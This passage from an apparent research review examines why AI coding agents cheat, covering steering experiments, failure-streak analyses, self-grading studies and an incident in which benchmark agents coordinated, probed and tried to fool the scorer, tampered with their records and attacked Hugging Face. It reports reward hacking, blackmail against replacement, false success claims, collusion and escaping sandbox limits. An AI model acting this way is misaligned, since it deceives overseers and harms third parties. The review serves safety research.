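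An example can't show whether the rise separates runs that cheat from runs that don't. The steering experiments are stronger evidence, because they covered a whole set of impossible coding tasks. Steering towards desperation made cheating more common, and steering towards calm made it less common. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, quote the rates from the full paper: desperation steering raised reward hacking from 5% to 70%. It also raised blackmail from 22% to 72% in a test where the model learned that an executive was about to replace it. (The blackmail test used an early version of the model, and the released version rarely does this.)

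When Anthropic reduced the "calm" vector, the model cheated more, with outbursts in capital letters. Increasing the "desperate" vector raised cheating just as much, but the model's reasoning sometimes looked composed and methodical. A company that reads transcripts for signs of panic could miss those cases.

Anthropic found that the vectors are mainly local, meaning that they represent the emotion relevant to what the model is writing or about to write. It would therefore be a mistake to picture a mood building up inside the model. A growing list of failures in the prompt could produce the pattern again at every step. The results don't show whether the model feels anything.

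### Cheats that came before any failure

If each failure pushes an agent closer to cheating, cheats should tend to follow long runs of failed tests. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) checked this with three newer Claude models on the *ImpossibleBench* puzzles in which one test has a wrong expected value. The agents could read and run the tests at any time. Baseline cheating rates differed widely between the models.

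| Model | Puzzles passed by cheating |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 90 (43%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 90 (5.6%) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 60 (3.3%) |

Nine more cheats came from runs with an extra warning in the prompt, for a total of 55. In every one, the agent wrote code that treated the faulty test as a special case. The median cheat came at turn 4 of a possible 30. Sixteen came before the agent had run any tests, and the other 39 came after at least one failed test run.

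Ghosh then used AUROC to compare the length of the failing streak before each cheat with the streaks in the 305 runs without cheating. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen cheating run has a longer streak than a randomly chosen run without cheating, with ties counted as half. For example, if two cheating runs had streaks of 1 and 4 and two other runs had streaks of 0 and 2, the cheating run would have the longer streak in three of the four pairs, for an AUROC of 0.75. If streak length carried no information about cheating, the AUROC would be 0.5.

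The result was 0.517, with an interval from 0.407 to 0.621, so the streak separated the two groups no better than chance. Sonnet alone gave 0.494. Longer runs have more time to accumulate failures, so Ghosh also measured the other runs at the turn when each cheat happened. The figure then fell to 0.439. A later batch of Sonnet runs gave 0.634 without this adjustment, but the interval was wide and included 0.5. With the adjustment, the figure was 0.446.

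The 16 cheats with no earlier failures lower the overall AUROC and could hide an effect among the other 39. Given the overall AUROC, the AUROC for those 39 alone could be as high as 0.73. But all 39 had at least one earlier failure by definition, which would inflate their AUROC even if failure had no influence on cheating.

Some agents also cheated early on the census task and in Vaid's experiments. But Ghosh's analysis was exploratory and covered short puzzles and models from one company. The records didn't include the models' reasoning, so they can't show what happened between reading the test and writing the cheat.

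### Bad news can arrive all at once

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the agents learned in different ways that honest work was hopeless. In Anthropic's example, the model ran its function and found that it was too slow. In Ghosh's puzzles, the agent could see that the test contradicted the description as soon as it read the file, so another failed test run added little information.

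A simple calculation produces both patterns without any distress. Suppose an agent is initially 80% sure that honest work can pass the tests, and that if it can, each attempt has a 40% chance of passing. The agent considers only its next attempt and cheats if that attempt has less than a 10% chance. After n failures, the chance is

0.4 × (0.8 × 0.6ⁿ) / (0.8 × 0.6ⁿ + 0.2).

The agent's chance of passing honestly is 32% at the start, 18.5% after three failures and 9.5% after five, so it cheats after the fifth failure. If it instead reads a test that no honest program can pass, the chance drops to zero and it cheats immediately.

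Cheating after repeated failure could therefore come from an accurate estimate of the odds, from something more like pressure, or from both. Giving the same feedback in gentler words might do less harm if the cause is pressure, but it won't help if the cause is the estimate, unless the new wording also hides the truth.

### Longer runs

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for pressure in longer runs. They had three open models write stories in which a task went well or badly. The 50 tasks included recovering data from a corrupted backup and tuning a neglected piano. The stories contained no cheating, and the instructions ruled out emotional language. Each model's "going badly" vector was the difference between its average activations on the two kinds of story.

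The researchers then showed the models a failed test result and a sentence saying how many failures there had been so far and how many seconds the test had taken. The vector grew stronger with more failures but not with more seconds. In Qwen3.6-27B, the model they studied most closely, the increase levelled off after about ten failures.

They also gave Qwen an impossible bug from *ImpossibleBench* and compared 48 runs in which it tampered with the tests with 48 in which it failed honestly. It typically cheated at turn 45, much later than in Ghosh's puzzles. Over the ten turns before the cheat, the strength of the vector rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the size of the activations, while it hardly changed in the honest runs. The size of the rise separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.77. After the cheat the vector fell to 0.8%, while in honest runs it was still at 5.6% near the end.

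The vector would make a poor alarm for cheating, though, because 73% of the honest runs at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated. A harness that stopped the agent at that level would interrupt most of the honest runs. Watching for a rise within a run seems more promising, but the evidence for it comes mainly from one model on one or two tasks.

The other two models fitted the pattern less well. Gemma-4-31B showed a smaller rise before it cheated on an impossible bug. On problems that had honest solutions, GPT-OSS-20B's vector was as high in honest failures as in cheats, so a high value indicated only that a run was going badly.

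The presence of a contradiction that the model could read can't fully explain the early cheating in Ghosh's puzzles. Qwen's tests also contradicted each other, and Qwen recognised this, but it kept trying honest fixes for longer. Qwen was a different model, and it was working on a real bug in a large program. It is unclear which of these differences delayed the cheating.

### What steering adds

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also tried to separate pressure from the belief that a task is impossible. On a bug where Qwen cheated in 97% of runs, they subtracted several vectors from its activations, each at the same strength.

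| Vector subtracted | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task is impossible | 80% |
| Task is hard but progressing | 77% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task is going badly | 39% |

Subtracting the "impossible" vector reduced cheating little more than subtracting one for nostalgia, which has nothing to do with the task. Subtracting the "going badly" vector reduced it much more. The model still identified the tests as contradictory, but it kept submitting honest fixes. The researchers then split the "going badly" vector into a part that resembled emotions such as desperation, shame and frustration, and a remainder. Subtracting the emotional part reduced cheating to 33%, while subtracting the remainder reduced it only to 70%. This is the best evidence that failure does more than change the model's estimate of the odds.

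But the steering was strong, shifting the activations by 25% of their size, while the natural rise before a cheat was 2.3 percentage points. Such a large shift can show that the pattern can change behaviour, but not how much cheating the natural rise causes. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues accept that the rise probably accounts for only part of the cheating.

A still larger dose eliminated cheating because the model could no longer recognise failure and so had no reason to cheat. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that a test had passed, even just after the harness output showed that the test had failed. This also made it useless for fixing bugs.

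Steering can also reduce cheating for reasons unrelated to the vector's meaning. In GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting the "going badly" vector cut cheating from 18.7% of runs to 4.0%. One of two random control vectors cut it to 1 run in 146, apparently because it made the model reason for much longer and solve more problems honestly.

*Emotion steering moves cheat*, a small experiment with Gemma-2-2B, complicates the link between calm and honesty. The experimenter told the model in the prompt that it had failed a coding test seven times and faced shutdown if it failed again. Each of three scenarios gave the model a different way to fake success. The experimenter steered the model towards a combination of calm and confidence in all three scenarios, and also away from that combination in two.

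| Way to cheat | No steering | Towards calm and confidence | Away from calm and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a flag marking the solution as verified | 26% | 44% | 4% |
| Copy a stored answer | 46% | 8% | 0% |
| Report success to a verification service | 56% | 43% | Not tested |

In the first scenario, the model cheated more when steered toward calm and confidence, whereas Anthropic found that calm made Claude cheat less. In the second, steering in either direction reduced cheating, so the steering may simply have disrupted the model. Calm alone left the rate in the first scenario nearly unchanged, at 22%. Confidence might therefore explain the increase, since a confident model could break rules more readily, but the calm and confidence vectors were nearly identical, so their effects are hard to separate.

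This evidence is weak because one person ran the experiment on a very small model, and differences below about 15 points could come from the AI judge that labelled the answers. The forum LessWrong also automatically rejected the write-up under its rule against AI-assisted writing. The results still show that an emotion vector's effect can depend on the kind of cheating available.

### Rejections compared with neutral replies

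Jhaveri and colleagues tested the effect of bad news more directly, by giving it to some agents and not others. In 72 scenarios, Gemma 3 27B received either up to seven rejections of its answers or the same number of neutral replies. It then had a chance to misbehave, for example by opening a forbidden answer key, claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle, or quitting.

The model misbehaved 49% of the time after seven neutral replies and 65% of the time after seven rejections. Almost all of the increase came from opening the answer key, which the model did 38 percentage points more often. The conversations were equally long, so length can't explain the difference.

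Frustration and desperation signals in the model's activations also helped predict misbehaviour, even after adjusting for the number of rejections. A signal one standard deviation higher was associated with about 31% higher odds of misbehaviour, which would raise a 50% chance to 57%. An AI judge's rating of how frustrated the model sounded did not predict it. This fits Anthropic's observation that a model can cheat while its text stays composed.

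Steering towards desperation lowered misbehaviour by 4.0 points, about as much as steering in a random direction (4.2), so it didn't reproduce the effect of rejection. Jhaveri and colleagues treat this as only weak evidence against a causal role for desperation because the steering doses were small.

This study comes closest of these to testing the effect of showing agents a verdict, since the agents heard either that they had failed or something neutral. But the rejections included no score or pass mark, and they gave the agents information as well as putting pressure on them. The main comparison is also between seven rejections and none, so it doesn't show whether each rejection added to the risk of cheating or the first few caused most of the increase.

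### What longer runs would need to show

More cheating in longer runs would not by itself show that failure causes cheating, because longer runs also give an agent more chances to cheat. If an agent had a constant 2% chance of cheating on each turn, however its work was going, it would cheat at least once in about 60% of 45-turn runs.

Agents may also need time to discover how to cheat. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), three models played ten games of the word-guessing puzzle Wordle in a row, with a memory of earlier games and a way to find the hidden answer. They often played several games, winning some and losing others, before they discovered how to find the answer. After that, they almost always used the same method again. A researcher who counted failures before the first cheat might conclude that repeated failure had pushed the agent to cheat, when it had only just learned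 how.

The opposite error, missing a real effect of failure, is also possible because the agents most inclined to cheat do so early and drop out of the comparison. Suppose 50 of 100 runs have a 50% chance of cheating on every turn. The other 50 have a 2% chance on the first turn, which doubles after each failure. On the first turn, 26 of the 100 runs cheat. On the second, about 14 of the remaining 74 do, so the rate falls from 26% to about 20%, even though failure doubled the risk for half of the agents. A similar pattern could hide an effect in Ghosh's data.

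A convincing experiment would therefore assign failures at random, as Jhaveri and colleagues did, but over dozens of turns of real work. Every agent would know about the shortcut from the start, and none could tell from the files whether the task was possible. After each attempt, one group would get no result, a second would learn only that the attempt had failed, and a third would also see a score such as "31 of 40 tests pass, 36 needed". Half of each group would be told, truthfully, that an honest solution exists, so that failures would have less effect on their estimate of the chance of finding one. If cheating in that half still rose with the number of failures, pressure would be the more likely cause. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether seeing the score affects cheating beyond the effect of knowing that the attempt failed.

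## What agents do when no score is shown

An agent that can't see a score still has to decide when its work is good enough. It may rely on its own opinion, which is often too generous, or it may try to find out how its work will be judged. Both can cause problems, which a company that hides its tests has to weigh against the cheating it wants to prevent.

### Agents as judges of their own work

When Anthropic asked agents to evaluate their own work, the agents tended to praise it confidently, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. This was most noticeable in design, where no test can settle whether a web page looks good. But agents also sometimes showed poor judgment on tasks with a clear right answer.

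The remedy was a separate evaluator, the second agent in the application-building harness described earlier. For web design, it opened each page in a browser, graded it on design quality, originality, craft and functionality, and wrote a detailed critique. The first agent then revised the page, and the cycle repeated 5 to 15 times. Scores generally rose before levelling off, though the engineer who built the harness often preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one.

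Separating the two roles wasn't enough, because the evaluator was also a language model and tended to grade generously. In early runs it found real faults, judged them minor, and approved the work. The engineer spent several rounds reading its logs, finding judgments that seemed wrong, and rewriting its instructions. Anthropic still found it far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make an agent critical of its own work.

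In one comparison, a single agent and the full harness each built a program for making video games. The single agent's program looked fine at first, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The harness's program worked but cost more than 20 times as much. Each setup was run only once, and the harness also included a planning agent that turned a one-sentence request into a 16-feature specification, so the evaluator can't be credited with the whole difference. With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic cut the evaluation to a single pass at the end and found even that unnecessary for tasks the model could do reliably alone.

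The web design agent got scores as well as criticism, and was told to refine its approach if the scores were improving and to try something different if they weren't. This example therefore supports having someone else judge the work, but it isn't evidence for or against showing the agent a number.

### Three judges for the same agent

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested how much it matters what the judge can see. An agent had six rounds to change a website's sign-up pages so that more visitors would register. If the judge accepted a change, it went live; otherwise, the harness restored the previous version. A simulation calculated how many of a fixed group of visitors would sign up, based on four features of the pages, such as their size and the number of steps. The agent had no access to the simulation.

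The agent and the task stayed the same while the judge varied. In the first arrangement, the harness relied on the agent's own report and accepted any change that came with a reason. In the second, a stronger model read the pages, the latest change and its own past verdicts, but couldn't see the number of sign-ups. It was instructed to reject changes by default and warned that decorative additions could put visitors off. In the third, an outside check accepted a change only if simulated sign-ups rose.

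Each arrangement had three runs, for 54 changes in total. The agent claimed that every change was an improvement, but 56% of them did not raise sign-ups. The sign-up figures below are averages across runs, and the starting average was 33.3.

| Judge | Changes accepted, out of 18 | Accepted changes that didn't help | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 18 | 10 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
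| Stronger model reading the pages | 9 | 4 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Outside check | 8 | 0 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The zero is true by definition, as Park and Choi point out, because the outside check accepts only changes that help.

In one run that relied on the agent's report, the first three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. The agent then made three more changes, adding a line about the site's popularity, an email box and a customer quotation, and sign-ups fell to 91. The agent recorded all six changes as improvements.

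The agent's claims are weaker evidence of poor judgment than they seem. Anyone asked to improve a page will propose changes they expect to help, and the first arrangement accepted every proposal by design. That arrangement shows what happens when nobody filters an agent's ideas, but it doesn't test how well an agent can assess its work when it tries.

The stronger model accepted 4 of the 10 changes that didn't help and 5 of the 8 that did. Picking nine of the changes at random would do at least that well about 32% of the time. The model approved a new opening section with a list of benefits, and sign-ups then fell by 23. It also rejected two rewrites that would have added 15 and 16 sign-ups, because it judged that they had broken some links.

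Park and Choi then gave the same model a task where success was visible in the pages. The task had five stated requirements, including an email field and 40 to 80 words of text. This time the model made no mistakes, so it had probably lacked information rather than ability on the first task. The agent's own report was still no use as a filter, because half of the changes it let through achieved nothing.

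The model's task was hard partly because the researchers had decided how the simulated visitors would respond and hadn't told it. But real visitors are hard to predict too. Park and Choi cite reports that about two-thirds of the ideas experts find plausible fail to improve a website's figures. The bank company would face the same problem. A second model could read the code and confirm that it handles dates as the instructions require, but it couldn't tell whether the program handles a bank's undocumented practices correctly without running it on that bank's statements.

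### How the outside check helped

The outside check probably helped by rejecting the agent's bad ideas rather than by teaching it what worked. In three extra runs, the agent was told only whether each change had been accepted, not how many people had signed up. It finished with an average of 110.0 sign-ups, close to the 113.0 with full figures. Bertran and colleagues also found that agents could manage with a single bit of feedback.

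The true figures also didn't visibly improve the agent's ideas, as 56% of its changes failed to help under each of the three judges. This comparison could hide some benefit, because the agent with the outside check was working on a better page, which is harder to improve. In an earlier version of the experiment, rejected changes stayed live, and final sign-ups showed no clear difference between the three judges.

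A company might therefore get much of the benefit by having the harness measure each version and keep the best, while telling the agent very little. Park and Choi didn't test an agent that was told nothing. The harness would also need a measure the agent can't fake, or it could keep the wrong version, as the harness in SpecBench did when it selected a lookup table over a real compiler.

Even an accurate measure can be too narrow. The simulation counted every sign-up, so it rewarded the agent for removing the step that verified email addresses. The stronger model rejected that change because it would only bring in unverified users. The experiment counted this as an error, but many website owners would also reject the change. Real sign-up figures are also noisy and slow to arrive, so a rule that accepts a change whenever sign-ups rise would sometimes keep a useless change or reject a good one.

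This was a small pilot with one agent model and one open-ended task. Park and Choi changed their definition of false progress. They had planned to count only accepted changes with exactly zero effect. By that standard none of the judges made a mistake, because every unhelpful change the judges accepted did harm. The paper reports the results under both definitions.

The idea for the experiment came from a real web service, where an agent worked for six weeks and judged each cycle by whether it had produced a new way of analysing the problem. It accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed at zero or flat. The agent noticed the stagnation, but analysing it also counted as progress. When an outside check on real results replaced the agent's own judgment, the agent moved from writing analyses to releasing changes. But the goal changed at the same time, so it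 is unclear which change caused the shift.

### Declaring success too early

If nobody else checks an agent's work, a company may have to rely on the agent to say when it is finished. In *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), agents designed simulated drones and submitted one design for a final test on 1,000 drones. In most versions of the game, around 75% had to survive. In 39 sessions, agents declared success with designs that fell clearly short. GLM-4.7 announced that its mission was complete before the result came in, and only 50.1% of its drones survived. MiniMax-M2 was confident that it had found the optimal design, but its design scored 31.9%. The paper concludes that an agent's own report of success is an unreliable signal to stop.

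Such claims were rare. Testing 30 models on 14 scenarios, with three trials and two ways of running each model, should have produced about 2,500 sessions, so 39 is under 2%. But a company can't tell which claims are false without checking them.

Some of these agents did see some results, because they could first test designs on up to ten batches from a supply of 200 drones. Results from such small batches are noisy, and a noisy score can make an agent overconfident, just as having no score can. Suppose an agent tests ten designs on 20 drones each, and every design really has a 50% survival rate. The chance that at least 15 of the 20 drones survive is about 2% for any one batch, but about 19% for at least one of the ten. If that happened, an agent that trusted its best batch would put that design's survival rate at 75% or more.

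### Agents that went looking for the scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve hidden text. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and gained access to parts of its systems.

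The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with access to the messages and about 1,300 records of what agents did and thought. They examined the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack around the hour when the most agents were joining. An agent could have more than one reason.

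| What the agent wanted | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents were mainly trying to learn about the scorer, and about 30% were mainly trying to find solutions or records. Many also had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something useful. The percentages are rough because an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, classified the agents' reasons, and the investigators didn't have time to check its work in detail. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model.

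Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without using the specified weakness. But their instructions said that they would fail if they got the flag this way, and the benchmark's published paper described a check for it. The agents concluded that a model would read the record of their actions and reject their flags, so they wanted to know how the check worked and how to fool it. At least 20% of the agents whose records METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with those records, and about 7% managed it in small tests.

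OpenAI had never implemented the check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents did all this for no improvement in their score.

The agents did not know what rule the scorer applied or how it had judged their work, and they tried to find out both. In one joint project, agents tried to learn whether the scorer had passed those that had already finished, and some risked failing their own task to get this information for the others.

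OpenAI's accounts put more weight than METR's on the search for answers. In July, OpenAI reported that the models had looked for secret information to cheat the evaluation. In August, it called attempts to look up solutions a primary driver of the incident. METR concluded that learning how to trick the scorer mattered more than finding legitimate solutions, partly because many agents were already confident that their tasks had none. The accounts agree that many agents continued the attack after they had found the correct flag, because of what they believed about the scorer.

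### Did secrecy cause the attack?

The incident had no comparison group of agents that were told how OpenAI would score them. A hidden score can't fully explain what happened, because most of the tens of thousands of agents never joined the message board. Agents on the board strongly influenced one another. Of the 533 that had been active there for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. One of them recognised that the attack was outside the scope of its task, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

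The agents may have studied the scorer and altered their records because OpenAI hadn't told them it checked only the flag. If they had known, they would have had no reason to do either. Thaman found that cheating rose when agents reached a step they couldn't check themselves, which is consistent with this explanation.

But it is unclear what OpenAI should have told the agents. If it had said that only the flag counted, they would probably have submitted the flags they got by cheating. That might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but it would have ruined the test. If OpenAI had really run the stricter check and told the agents so, it would only have confirmed the belief that led them to attack. A running score could have made things worse by letting the agents try different ways of fooling the scorer until one worked.

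The other reading is that the agents had a strong drive to pass and would have tried to do so some other way. OpenAI describes similar behaviour from May, before these tests began. During training, it unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task, completing a spreadsheet using files that the agent couldn't reach, and the agent tried to get round the block on internet access. A few days later, an agent that needed a missing protein file left a message asking other agents to supply it. Another agent looked for the same file on Hugging Face, using someone else's credentials. These agents were trying to get the missing material, not information about the scorer.

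Training may also have strengthened the habit of looking for the scorer. In one training run that contributed to the main model in the incident, agents searched more and more often for hidden files and evaluation code, and the training reinforced this behaviour. A model with that habit might inspect its scorer even after its developer had explained the rules.

Chen and colleagues' drone game offers some evidence that feedback doesn't stop an agent from looking for hidden information. Agents could see how many drones survived each trial, though they had a limited number of trials. One model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, still often searched the simulator for its hidden settings. Agents had plenty to gain by looking. In runs where they picked up the scenario's hidden name, survival was 18.5 percentage points higher on average than after the researchers removed the name.

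On balance, the second reading better explains why agents started breaking the rules, since they had done so in May with no apparent interest in the scorer. The first better explains why agents kept going for days after they had the correct flag. The May episodes can't show that an attack on this scale would have happened if the agents had known how OpenAI would score them.

Both readings depend on tasks that the agents couldn't complete honestly. METR reports the benchmark authors' estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs may be impossible to exploit in the intended way. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, according to OpenAI, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task from that group was therefore about

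(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700. OpenAI names the lack of a safe exit from difficult tasks as one of the problems. An exit option might have given these agents something better to do than study the scorer, whether or not they could see a score, but nobody has tested that on agents like these.
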